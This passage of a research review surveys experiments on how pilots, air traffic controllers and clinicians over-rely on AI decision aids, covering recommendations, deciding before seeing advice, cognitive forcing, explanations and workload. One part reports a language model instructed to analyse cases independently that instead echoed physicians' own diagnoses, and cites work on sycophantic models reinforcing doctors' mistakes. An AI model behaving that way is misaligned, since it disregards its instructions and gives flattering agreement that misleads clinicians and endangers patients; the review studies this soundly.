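Zhang and colleagues expected the AI to increase over-reliance, so they used a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in that direction only. Comparing recommendations with the baseline gave p = 0.02, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 2% of the time. The results for continuous hints (p = 0.14) and for both together (p = 0.28) were not significant.

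With only eight pilots per group, even the significant result is uncertain. Pilots with recommendations were six times as likely to over-rely as baseline pilots, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.92 to 39 times, so there could be no effect or a very large one. The researchers also made three comparisons, and the simplest correction for multiple comparisons would raise the p-value from 0.02 to 0.06.

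The right-hand column of the table gives another reason for caution, because two of the baseline pilots avoided Hanover for reasons other than traffic, such as Berlin being closer, and so escaped the trap partly by luck. If we count only the pilots who acted on the traffic problem, the baseline leads recommendations by 5 to 2, which could easily be chance. The apparent safety benefit of adding continuous hints to recommendations could also easily be chance (3 of 8 against 6 of 8, with a p-value of about 0.16 on the one-sided test).

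The heart attack scenario shows why the experiment needed a baseline. The aid recommended Casablanca, and 31 of the 32 pilots chose it, but so did seven of the eight baseline pilots, who had no recommendation. Without the baseline, the pilots would have seemed to rely heavily on the advice.

### Checking an answer or building one

Zhang and colleagues explain the Hanover result by the direction in which pilots reasoned. Pilots reason backward when they start from a recommended airport and look for reasons to reject it, and forward when they start from the situation, work out what matters and then compare airports.

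The two methods can lead to different answers even when the pilot is careful. A pilot who checks Hanover against the table will find nothing seriously wrong with its weather, runway or fuel figures. The table doesn't include traffic, so checking it won't reveal that problem. A pilot who starts from the closure is more likely to ask where the other aircraft will go. In the group with recommendations alone, three pilots set the aid's suggestions aside and thought independently, and the only two who raised traffic were among them.

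Continuous hints were meant to encourage forward reasoning by letting pilots prepare a plan before anything went wrong. This worked best in the heart attack scenario, where several pilots had already picked Casablanca for an urgent emergency, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan. Pilots with both hints and recommendations decided 82 seconds faster on average than pilots with recommendations alone, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

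After the engine failure, pilots with any of the three AI versions decided 85 to 119 seconds faster than baseline pilots. The smallest gain, for recommendations alone, was not quite statistically significant. Decision times hardly differed in the airport closure scenario, where pilots were in no hurry. Pilots given only recommendations were never clearly faster than those given only continuous hints, apparently because they used the time they saved to check the recommendation.

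These times exclude any minutes pilots spent studying the hints before the emergency. Studying in advance is worthwhile during a quiet cruise, but it would be less so for a doctor who has no quiet period before each patient. Preparation also helps only if the emergency resembles the one the user prepared for. Most pilots had planned for an urgent landing, and that plan was of little use when Hamburg closed and they had plenty of time.

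The pilots also worked alone. Airliners normally have two pilots, and the second might have thought of the traffic, so we can't infer from the experiment how often a real crew would have flown to Hanover.

### Highlights, hidden detail and editable criteria

Half of the pilots with continuous hints chose Hanover without considering traffic, although their version of the aid made no recommendations. The colours may partly explain this. Berlin and some other airports had slightly wet runways, which the aid marked in red. Baseline pilots, who saw the same runway data without colour, dismissed it in a few words or didn't mention it. Many of the pilots who saw the red marks also judged the runways safe but found the colour hard to ignore, and one said "red is always intuitively, it doesn't look so good".

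A highlight can therefore act as an unintended recommendation. Pilots were also less wary of highlights than of recommendations. All 32 accepted highlights, but 11 rejected recommendations or found them unhelpful. If a designer removes recommendations to prevent over-reliance but keeps the colours, users still receive a less obvious kind of advice.

Prompts that direct a user's attention can also have side effects. *Digital Assistant in Aviation* (Causse, Imbert and colleagues, 2025) describes an aid that tracks a pilot's eyes and plays a voice alert, such as "check speed", when the pilot has neglected an instrument for too long. In a test with five professional pilots, the alerts drew their eyes to the neglected instruments. But in easy landings, the alerts slightly increased workload and made the pilots hold their speed less accurately.

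Users often want an aid to bring information together but complain when it shows too much. Thirty of the 32 pilots in the diversion experiment said the main benefit was a quick overview of information they otherwise collect from several sources, but six found the full table overwhelming. Causse and colleagues report that pilots said HARVIS, an experimental aid that suggests new routes, sometimes displayed so much data that it increased their workload.

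One remedy is detail on demand, where the aid opens with a summary and the user can ask for progressively finer information. Bach and colleagues found support for this design in their review, especially where time is short. The design suits supporting evidence, such as the measurements behind a diagnosis, but not warnings, because a user has to suspect a problem before asking about it.

Editable criteria let users challenge an aid's recommendations. Pilots in the diversion experiment could change requirements, such as the minimum fuel on arrival, and see how the recommendations changed. Some did this because the preset values seemed wrong. Others did it because the aid had not recommended the airport they preferred, and they relaxed the criteria until that airport appeared, then took this as confirmation of their choice.

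That confirmation is worth little if the pilot changed the criteria only to get it. Editing was more useful when one pilot tried to make the aid's result match his choice, failed, and reconsidered. Editing also can't add a factor that the aid doesn't include. For example, no pilot could have set a limit on traffic at Hanover, though one suggested adding a blank column for factors the designers had not foreseen.

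### Should the person or the AI go first?

Several pilots suggested that the aid should show its recommendation only after the crew had made a decision. One compared this to good practice between a captain and a first officer. If the captain names a preferred airport before asking for the first officer's view, the first officer will probably just agree.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses before seeing the output, and could then revise them. The two middle rows of the table cover only the findings on which radiologists normally agree, where the correct answer is most certain.

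| | AI shown from the start | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Average time per X-ray | 191 seconds | 189 seconds |

Deciding first made the radiologists less likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. After seeing its output, they changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, which was about 5% of the answers that conflicted with it. They also rated the AI as less useful than the other group did. Unexpectedly, the extra step did not measurably add time, though individual speeds varied so much that a moderate difference could have gone undetected.

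On these figures, deciding first lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points when the AI is right and raises it by 4 when the AI is wrong. It would raise overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than a third of the time, but this AI was wrong on about 6% of all findings. The margins of error are wide, but the calculation shows why a step that protects against bad advice can still lower average accuracy. The order hardly mattered for findings that needed urgent care. The radiologists reported 67% of those that the AI flagged when they saw its output from the start and 65% when they decided first. They may have examined such findings more carefully in either case.

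Deciding first also had no overall advantage in a later trial with doctors. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 customised for collaboration. One group consulted the AI from the start. The other answered first, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, which wrote its own analysis and compared it with theirs.

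The AI-second group scored 75% before consulting the AI and 82% afterward. The AI-first group scored 85%, but the difference between the groups' final scores could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher, a statistically significant difference. It was also faster, averaging 631 seconds per case against 688, but this difference was not significant.

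The AI alone scored 87%, and its advice contained no planted errors, so physicians generally had more to gain than to lose by following it. The trial is good evidence that either order can help when the AI is strong, but much weaker evidence about which order protects patients when the AI fails. Even with this AI, the AI-second group's scores on the final diagnosis and next steps fell after the consultation in 12 cases and rose in 52.

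Everett and colleagues also instructed the language model, when it acted as a second reader, to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers, but it evidently did not. In a sample of cases where it had received those answers, its supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% where it had not received them.

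If a doctor tells a language model their mistaken judgement, the model may repeat it, and the doctor may take the reply as a second opinion. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* warns of a loop in which the doctor's guess sways the model and the model's confident reply then reassures the doctor. It suggests recording both judgements separately before either side sees the other's, but did not test this. Software could do this by sending the model only the case, so that its answer is independent of the doctor's, and withholding that answer until the doctor has recorded one.

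Other evidence suggests that deciding first partly protects people from bad advice. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a randomised experiment in which trainee teachers who answered first were less easily misled. Committing to a first answer might also make people resist good advice, according to the paper. The radiographers and students tested by Rainey and colleagues all judged the X-rays first, yet wrong AI feedback lowered their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points. The dermatologists in the experiment by Küper and colleagues also answered first, and they ignored nearly all the advice that would have corrected them. Neither of these last two experiments had a group that saw the AI's advice first, so their results can't be attributed to the order.

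### Advice only on request or only in disagreement

An aid can also be designed to give advice only when the user asks. This avoids interrupting people who don't need help, but people who are confidently wrong have no reason to ask. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, 14 of the 43 physicians in the AI-second group never asked the AI anything beyond the required step, although all 14 changed some answers after reading its analysis. If they could have skipped that analysis, some might have missed corrections they were willing to accept.

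Another option is to show advice only when it contradicts the user. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested this on a yes-or-no task. When the AI was wrong, it contradicted participants in 74% of cases, and they kept their correct answer in 84% of those. When the AI was right, it contradicted them in only 11% of cases, and they kept their wrong answer in 41% of those.

Together, these rates mean that participants lost about 12 correct answers for every 100 cases in which the AI was wrong and gained about 6 for every 100 in which it was right. If the rates stayed the same with a different AI, participants would gain more correct answers than they lost once it was right more than about two-thirds of the time. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, their accuracy would rise by about 4 percentage points. In the experiment, participants who saw advice only when the AI disagreed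 with them followed it less than those who always saw it, but the two groups' overall performance did not differ significantly.

Causse and colleagues describe the Cognitive Shadow, a prototype that learns how a particular pilot decides whether to continue or abort an unstable landing approach and alerts the pilot when a choice departs from that pattern. In a study with three experienced pilots, the individual models predicted about 89% of decisions. An aid like this might catch a tired pilot's lapse, but it would stay silent if the pilot repeated a habitual mistake. Users will probably take that silence as agreement, even though it indicates only that the choice fits their past decisions. The study showed that the models could predict decisions, but not that the alerts improved them.

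### Making people think first

Requiring users to decide before they see advice is one form of cognitive forcing, a step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes them think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea, which predates its use with AI, to medicine and aviation, with examples such as checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and a rule that doctors must name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

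The best-known test with an AI aid is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). In this online experiment, 199 members of the public picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly in 75% of the pictures. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

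| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the right ingredient across all pictures | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, but people without AI were still far better at the pictures that the AI got wrong. Forcing also barely improved overall accuracy, apparently because participants did worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that in those cases about 67% of them picked the right ingredient with forcing, compared with about 72% without it. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer a delay or a button over an initial answer.

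Buçinca and colleagues also found that when the AI was wrong, people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A developer who chose a design by its ratings could pick the one that protected least against the AI's errors. But the finding is a correlation, and it may arise partly because people who notice an AI's errors have good reason to like it less. Average trust and preference ratings were only slightly lower with forcing, and the differences were not significant.

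The benefits seemed greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Forcing reduced their over-reliance from 77% to 57%. Among the other participants it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. However, both groups became much better at picking the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, so the difference in benefit may be smaller than it appears from those figures.

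Later results have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, particularly among people low in need for cognition. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance and classed the effect of design changes, not only forcing steps, as positive in seven, negative in five and absent or unclear in six. Twenty of the 22 studies tested novices, so they are weak evidence of how pilots or doctors would respond.

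The difficulty of the task may explain some of the disagreement. A pause helps if the user can work out a better answer during it. Many people can spot the bread on a plate of food, but even specialists find it hard to predict violence, so someone who thinks longer may still have no better answer than the AI's. If so, forcing a pause is best suited to decisions where users have relevant knowledge they might not otherwise use, such as a pilot's knowledge of what happens when a major airport closes.

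### What checking costs in time

An aid that makes users check more may also slow them down. Bach and colleagues report that one system in pathology, where doctors examine tissue for signs of disease, made users 35% more efficient. But users of another system took 1 minute 17 seconds longer because they had to interpret and verify its output.

The faster system, by Lindvall and colleagues, leads pathologists through the regions of an image that might contain a tumour. According to Zhang and colleagues, its designers set it to flag too many regions rather than too few, so that a pathologist who found nothing in them could be fairly sure that the rest of the image was clear. The slower system, xPath by Gu and colleagues, presents findings on several criteria, with the evidence for each available on request, so its users had more to read and verify.

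Whether an aid saves time can depend on whether the user still searches the areas it didn't flag. Suppose a pathologist needs six minutes to search an image, and an aid flags ten regions that take 15 seconds each to check. Checking only those regions takes two and a half minutes, but also searching the rest of the image as before can bring the total to as much as eight and a half.

Most of the time saved therefore comes from not looking where the aid found nothing, which is also how omission errors happen. A hospital that wants the faster workflow needs to know how many tumours lie outside the flagged regions, which a figure for time saved doesn't show. The extra 77 seconds with xPath could be worthwhile if they led pathologists to catch errors they would otherwise have missed.

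## Do explanations help users catch the AI's errors?

Having the AI explain its output can make checking faster. Doctors and controllers who see the AI's reasons may notice when those reasons are bad. But an explanation may also make any answer look sound, even a wrong one, so that users check less.

### Five kinds of explanation

| Kind | Example | What the user can check |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map | Colours over the part of a chest X-ray that most influenced a diagnosis | Whether that part of the image is relevant |
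| Influential factors | Red and green bars for the factors that lengthen or shorten a predicted take-off delay | Whether those factors ought to matter |
| Similar cases | A typical X-ray of pneumonia next to the patient's X-ray | Whether the two look alike |
| Written rationale | A paragraph that argues from the findings on a scan to a diagnosis | Whether the findings are there and the argument follows |
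| Display of the plan | Lines on a radar screen for the route the AI intends each aircraft to take | Whether the routes keep the aircraft apart |

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives an example of how an explanation could help a user catch an error. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights something outside the lung, the user has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. But the paper also cites experiments in which people trusted advice more just because it came with an explanation, in one case regardless of how good the explanation was.

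An AI can also be wrong for a plausible reason. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. But the review ends by calling the film terrible, so only someone who reads the rest will find the mistake. Similarly, a list of influential factors leaves out anything the system did not consider, such as the traffic at Hanover that some pilots asked about in the diversion experiment.

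An explanation may help users understand the advice, make them more willing to accept it, or help them detect errors in it. It can have one of these effects without the others. A controller who understands why an aid recommends a left turn may reject the advice as a result, and a doctor who finds an explanation convincing may be more likely to follow wrong advice. A study that measured only understanding or acceptance therefore can't show whether explanations make decisions safer.

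### Explanations for chest X-rays

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan ran a study that gave clinicians a good chance to notice an AI's bad reasoning. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states between April 2022 and January 2023, according to The Hospitalist. Each clinician read nine cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition.

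Clinicians assessed the first two cases without AI, and 73% of their judgements were right. For the next six, they saw AI predictions. AHRQ's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), a summary by a US government health agency, adds that in three of the six, the predictions came from systematically biased models. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used. For the biased models, these parts had nothing to do with the illness.

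| Change in accuracy from 73% | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard models | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased models | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Clinicians were 1.5 points more accurate with explanations when they used the standard models and 2.2 points more accurate when they used the biased ones. If they had used the explanations to spot bad reasoning, the benefit should have been much larger for the biased models. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had thought the flaws were obvious and was surprised that clinicians relied on the biased models anyway. Accuracy fell mostly because clinicians diagnosed illnesses that patients did not have.

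The experiment can't show whether clinicians overlooked the explanations, misunderstood them, or noticed the flaw and followed the advice anyway. The researchers acknowledged that other clinicians, such as radiologists, who spend far more time looking at X-rays, might have understood the explanations better.

Another American experiment, run in 2022 and published in 2024, did include radiologists. In it, 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice that was wrong for two of the X-rays. Some physicians saw a box around the area that supported the AI's diagnosis, while the others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested illness for comparison.

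| | Box on the X-ray | Typical X-ray for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The boxes helped physicians accept right advice but did not help them reject wrong advice. The small difference in the second row could easily be chance. Physicians also spent less time considering advice when they saw a box, and they followed it more readily whether it was right or wrong. Yet they did not rate advice with boxes as significantly more useful, so their ratings gave little sign of how the boxes affected their decisions.

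Each physician saw six right and two wrong suggestions, so these rates imply an overall accuracy of 75.5% with boxes and 70.5% with comparisons. The experiment also can't show whether either kind of explanation was better than none, because no group saw the advice without one.

Showing users similar cases worked better in an earlier experiment. *Explainable AI for medical imaging* (Folke, Yang and colleagues, 2021) used examples to explain an AI's pneumothorax diagnoses. Medical experts who saw the examples could predict the AI's diagnoses, which is good evidence of understanding. They were also more likely to approve a diagnosis when it was right than when it was wrong. But experts can often judge a diagnosis from the X-ray, so the second finding by itself doesn't show how much the examples helped.

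Kaufman and Kirsh studied how radiologists convince one another of a diagnosis in *Explainable AI And Visual Reasoning* (2023). They argue that radiologists don't trust heat maps because the maps leave out much of the evidence for a diagnosis, and that AI explanations should instead resemble radiologists' own justifications. Such explanations might well be more persuasive, but they would be safer only if the evidence they presented looked weaker when the AI was wrong.

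### Later trials and reviews in medicine

The format of a language model's explanation seems to matter. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared formats in radiology. According to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, a trade article about the study, step-by-step reasoning led to the most accurate diagnoses and to more appropriate reliance on the model. A differential diagnosis, which lists the possible illnesses, made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions, even though they know the format well.

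Separate steps may give a radiologist specific claims to check against the scan, whereas a list may lead the radiologist to assume that the alternatives have already been weighed. If so, the familiar list format would be riskier partly because it resembles a careful colleague's work.

The evidence for heat maps is less encouraging. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found a low risk of bias in only eight of its studies (15.7%). In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with the AI's prediction, and finally with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heat map. The last gain was not statistically significant, and it might have come from seeing each scan again.

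The study that the reviewers considered most rigorous randomly assigned 118 people to three kinds of explanation. Participants gave counterfactual images the highest ratings for understanding, trust and satisfaction. These images show how the original image would have to change for the AI to give a different answer. But the participants were not medical experts, and a high rating for understanding doesn't mean someone would notice a wrong diagnosis.

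*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* addresses error detection more directly. Radiologists used AI to judge how far a cancer had spread and discussed three kinds of explanation in interviews. The first let them check individual lesions and find errors there, but not errors in how the AI had combined the lesions into a cancer stage. The second matched clinical reasoning and inspired the most trust, but took more effort to use. Radiologists found the third abstract and not very useful, but their confidence in the AI fell when this explanation exposed errors in the overall decision.

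Much of the other medical research is about whether clinicians accept AI. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, a systematic review, covers seven studies of medical imaging, four of which linked explanations to higher trust. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that clinicians who agreed with the AI trusted it only slightly more when its reasons overlapped with their own (a correlation of 0.09).

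*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases where the AI's advice was correct, so its result is evidence about under-reliance but not about error detection.

According to *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI*, another systematic review, clinicians care more about why an AI reached a particular result than about how the model works in general. They want to know which factors it used, how certain the result is and what similar cases looked like. Designers who follow these preferences may build a tool that clinicians want to use, but they would still have to test whether it helps clinicians find the AI's errors.

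### The MAHALO experiment

In the MAHALO project, Westin and colleagues tested explanations and strategic conformance together in air traffic control. They analysed data from 32 of the 34 controllers who took part in Italy and Sweden. The controllers first worked without advice, resolving 36 simulated conflicts between aircraft. Four to six weeks later, they supervised an automated agent that detected conflicts and recommended a new heading for one of the aircraft.

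Each controller saw two conflicts nine times each, once for every combination of three sources of advice and three displays.

| | Sources of advice | Displays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A personal model based on the controller's own solutions | A line for the recommended heading |
| 2 | A group model based on many controllers' solutions | The line and a diagram of safe and unsafe headings and speeds |
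| 3 | An optimised model that ignored controllers' preferences | The line, the diagram and a text that explained the solution, including the intended distance between the aircraft |

Controllers could accept the advice as given, adjust the heading or choose a different solution. The researchers also measured response time, workload and how much controllers changed the intended distance. Controllers rated how much they agreed with the advice, how similar it was to their own solution and how well they understood it.

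Averaged across the three sources of advice, more transparency had no significant effect on any of these measures, though there was a non-significant trend towards controllers responding less favourably to more detail. In one Italian traffic conflict, the effect depended significantly on the source. As the display became more detailed, controllers agreed more with the group model's advice but less with the personal and optimised advice.

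The source of the advice had clearer effects, but they differed between the two countries. Italian controllers agreed most with the optimised advice in one conflict, whereas Swedish controllers agreed with it least in one of theirs. The optimised advice itself also differed, since in Italy the model recommended a small, early turn that would leave about 7 nautical miles between the aircraft, while in Sweden it intervened later and left more than 10.

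Westin and colleagues think the detailed displays let controllers see where the advice differed from what they preferred. A bare line doesn't show how far apart the aircraft will pass. If text gives the distance as 10 nautical miles, a controller who normally leaves 7 can see that the turn is wider than necessary and reduce it.

The researchers divided the controllers by how close their usual distance was to the one in the optimised advice. In one Italian conflict with the most detailed display, the typical controller in the closer group kept the recommended distance exactly, while the typical controller in the other group changed it by 2.57 nautical miles.

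This interpretation is plausible but not well established. Each group had only seven or nine controllers, and the researchers made many comparisons. The gap also appeared with the simpler displays, though it was not statistically significant there, so the detailed text can't be its only cause.

If the interpretation is right, lower acceptance does not mean the displays failed. Westin and colleagues argue that transparency should help users decide whether advice suits the situation, which will sometimes lead them to reject it. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, turned the project's results into design guidelines, including one that more transparency supports better understanding. The ratings do not clearly support that, but there was little room for improvement because most Swedish controllers already rated their understanding of the personal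 advice at 5 or 6 out of 6 when they saw only the line.

Like the earlier experiment at Shannon, this one included no planted unsafe advice, so it did not test error detection. Cocchioni and colleagues conclude that "as long as the system is doing the right thing, transparency is not required". Controllers may not need transparency to accept the system's advice, but they still need a way to find out whether the system is right.

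### When do controllers want an explanation?

*Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) tested a heat map with 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 student controllers in Toulouse. An algorithm recommended ways to resolve conflicts between aircraft. One version of the display showed only the recommended routes, while the other added a heat map of the alternatives the algorithm had explored, with safe areas in green and dangerous ones in red. Unlike a heat map on an X-ray, this one lets the user check what would happen if an aircraft turned the other way.

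With the heat map, brain recordings indicated a lower mental workload, and participants said they were more willing to use the tool. Both results were barely statistically significant (p = 0.034 and p = 0.048). Participants did not expect the heat map to improve their work any more than the plain display would. In interviews, the experts preferred the plain display and worried that the heat map would clutter the screen and hide critical information.

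Cartocci and colleagues suggest that such tools could lead to fewer errors, but they used questionnaires, interviews and brain recordings, which can't show whether controllers caught more of the algorithm's mistakes. A lower workload might mean that the heat map made the advice easier to understand, or that controllers were checking it less.

Some controllers may not always want an explanation. In a 2025 interview study, researchers asked eight licensed controllers from four countries when they would need one. All eight wanted explanations for writing reports, seven for justifying a decision to a supervisor and six for learning from the AI. Only four clearly wanted one when they disagreed with the advice. When the advice matched their own assessment, seven said they didn't need an explanation, and the eighth wanted one only on request.

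These answers make sense for people with little time to read, but an aid that gives explanations only when it disagrees with controllers would not help them catch mistakes that they and the AI both make.

The controllers also wanted short messages during live traffic and fuller explanations afterwards. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a display that could provide the fuller explanations. Controllers and instructors can replay a conflict step by step and see the strategy that the AI agent selected and the resulting changes to its plan. A replay can't prevent the error it shows, but it could help instructors find mistakes that the agent keeps making.

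In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), Procter, De Ath and colleagues asked controllers to think aloud while watching two AI agents manage simulated traffic. The controllers found faults in the AI's decisions. The display marked the aircraft that each agent identified as relevant to a decision. It also showed the routes planned by Falcon, which optimises the routes of several aircraft together. The other agent, Hawk, is a simpler rule-based system that does not plan beyond its next instruction.

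The display helped controllers see that Hawk was too cautious. Hawk had marked an aircraft as relevant because another was catching up with it, but the second aircraft was only 12 knots faster, which the controllers considered "basically nothing". They also noticed that Hawk was still steering an aircraft that could have returned to its own navigation. Falcon's complete plans gave them more to check, but one comment was that "it is a lot to interpret". Controllers became more negative about an agent when they saw it repeat a mistake.

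These signs of error detection are encouraging but preliminary. Procter and colleagues did not test a version without the displays, and experienced controllers might have noticed some of the faults anyway. The controllers were also only watching, and would have less time to examine the agent's choices if they were responsible for the traffic.

### Does an explanation have to make checking cheaper?

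Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit of getting the answer right. On this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier. A simplified version of the rule is that a check is worthwhile when:

Effort of checking < chance that the AI is wrong × value of catching an error

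If catching an error is worth 20 minutes of a user's effort and the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, checking a case is worth two minutes on average.

- If a check takes one minute without an explanation, the user will check anyway, and the explanation adds little.
- If a check takes ten minutes without an explanation and one minute with it, the explanation makes checking worthwhile.
- If a check takes ten minutes either way, the explanation doesn't help.

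If the AI improves until it is wrong in only 1% of cases, a check is worth only 12 seconds on average. So as AI becomes more accurate, explanations would have to become quicker to use to remain worth checking, unless the remaining errors are much more serious.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account with 731 online participants in five experiments. In the first, 340 people had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. The AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. Half the participants saw only the AI's suggested exit, and the other half also saw a highlighted path to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

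The highlighted path reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy in the largest mazes, but it did not reduce over-reliance in small or medium-sized ones. The researchers had expected a benefit in the medium-sized mazes too. In later experiments, over-reliance fell more when explanations were easier to check. It also fell when participants could earn more for a correct answer.

These experiments gave explanations a considerable advantage, because the explanation for every wrong answer contained a visible error. If the line showing a suggested path goes through a wall, the user can see that the path is wrong. But a heat map for a wrong diagnosis may cover exactly the part of the lung that a good radiologist would examine, and so give no sign of the error.

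A person and an AI show complementarity when they perform better together than either does alone. Fok and Weld argue that explanations produce it only if they let the person verify the AI's answer. In a table of 29 results from earlier experiments, they judged that five involved such explanations, and all five showed complementarity. None of the other 24 clearly did. In three of those, the team outperformed both the person and the AI, but people did as well when given only the AI's answer and its confidence.

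Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and knowing the results may have influenced them. The five successes also came from mazes, trivia and other questions with definite answers. Only one of the 29 results concerned treating patients, and it was among the failures.

### Which results fit the account?

The neurosurgeons' results are consistent with this. A heat map on a brain scan shows which parts of the scan influenced the AI, but the surgeon still has to interpret them. *Culture-Based Explainable Human-Agent Deconfliction* (2019) is also consistent. It had people play a computer game where they avoided collisions by following right-of-way rules, and explanations helped more when there were more rules.

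The MAHALO results also fit this account. Each conflict involved only two aircraft, so an experienced controller could probably judge the advice quickly from the line alone. Participants in the study by Cartocci and colleagues thought AI support would be less useful for two-aircraft conflicts than for larger ones. A fair test in air traffic control would use complicated conflicts, include some unsafe advice and count how often controllers caught it with each display.

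Fok and Weld's reasoning also suggests that such a display should show alternatives alongside the AI's choice. If a user has to decide which of three exits from a maze is closest, Fok and Weld expect a path to the AI's chosen exit to help little, because the user would still have to solve the maze for the other two. Paths to all three would let the user compare them. By the same logic, a controller could judge whether a route was the best one more easily from a display of alternatives, such as the Toulouse heat map, than from the recommended route alone.

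The chest X-ray experiments are harder to reconcile with the account. A box on the image shows physicians where to look, which should make the advice easier to check. Physicians did spend less time on the advice when it came with a box, but they caught no more errors. The box may help them find a suspicious area faster without helping them judge what is there.

The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues poses a different problem for Fok and Weld's account. Clinicians were less accurate with the biased models than without AI, even though the explanations made it easy to see when a prediction was based on an irrelevant part of the X-ray. They could have avoided most of the loss by ignoring those predictions. Fok and Weld could reply that a flawed explanation doesn't reveal the right diagnosis, so the clinician still has to work it out, but this doesn't explain why clinicians did worse than without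 AI. To explain that, their account would have to add that the clinicians lacked the knowledge or attention to use what the explanations showed.

Fok and Weld include the user's knowledge among their conditions. But if researchers decide only afterwards that an explanation was too hard to verify, their account can explain almost any failure. Researchers could avoid this by measuring how long users take to check an answer with and without the explanation, and then predicting which explanations will reduce over-reliance.

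Fok and Weld's account is most useful where an AI can point to evidence that settles the question. Their example is an answer about where Albert Einstein was born, supported by a sentence from a trusted source. A medical aid could warn that a patient is allergic to a drug and quote the entry in their record, which a doctor could check in seconds. The doctor would still have to search the record for allergies the aid missed.

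## How do workload, risk, liability and regulation shape reliance?

Checking an AI's answer takes time that the user could spend on something else. A pathologist with one slide to read has time for a ten-minute check, but one with forty slides has to take those minutes from other patients. The same person may therefore use the same aid differently on a quiet day and a busy one. The consequences users face for a mistake may also affect how they use the aid.

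### Monitoring while doing something else

The classic evidence on workload comes from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), in which 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They were supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed. For some participants, the routine's detection rate stayed either low or high throughout. For others, it switched between the two every ten minutes.

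After about 20 minutes, people using an automated routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people using one whose reliability kept changing. But when monitoring was their only task, participants noticed failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied. They could evidently monitor the routine but stopped giving it enough attention when they had other work.

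Giving steering priority over the automated gauges is partly a sensible way to divide attention. Steering suffers as soon as the pilot neglects it, while a gauge that the automation is already monitoring usually doesn't need a second look. But that can't be the whole explanation, because a routine with constantly low reliability needed close attention and didn't get it. Perhaps changes in reliability kept reminding people that the routine could fail, a reminder that most hospital software doesn't provide.

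The students in Skitka's experiment and the drone pilots whom Wickens and colleagues tested also did several tasks at once. A radiologist who reads scans without interruption may therefore make errors less often than they did, and a nurse who looks after six patients may make them more often.

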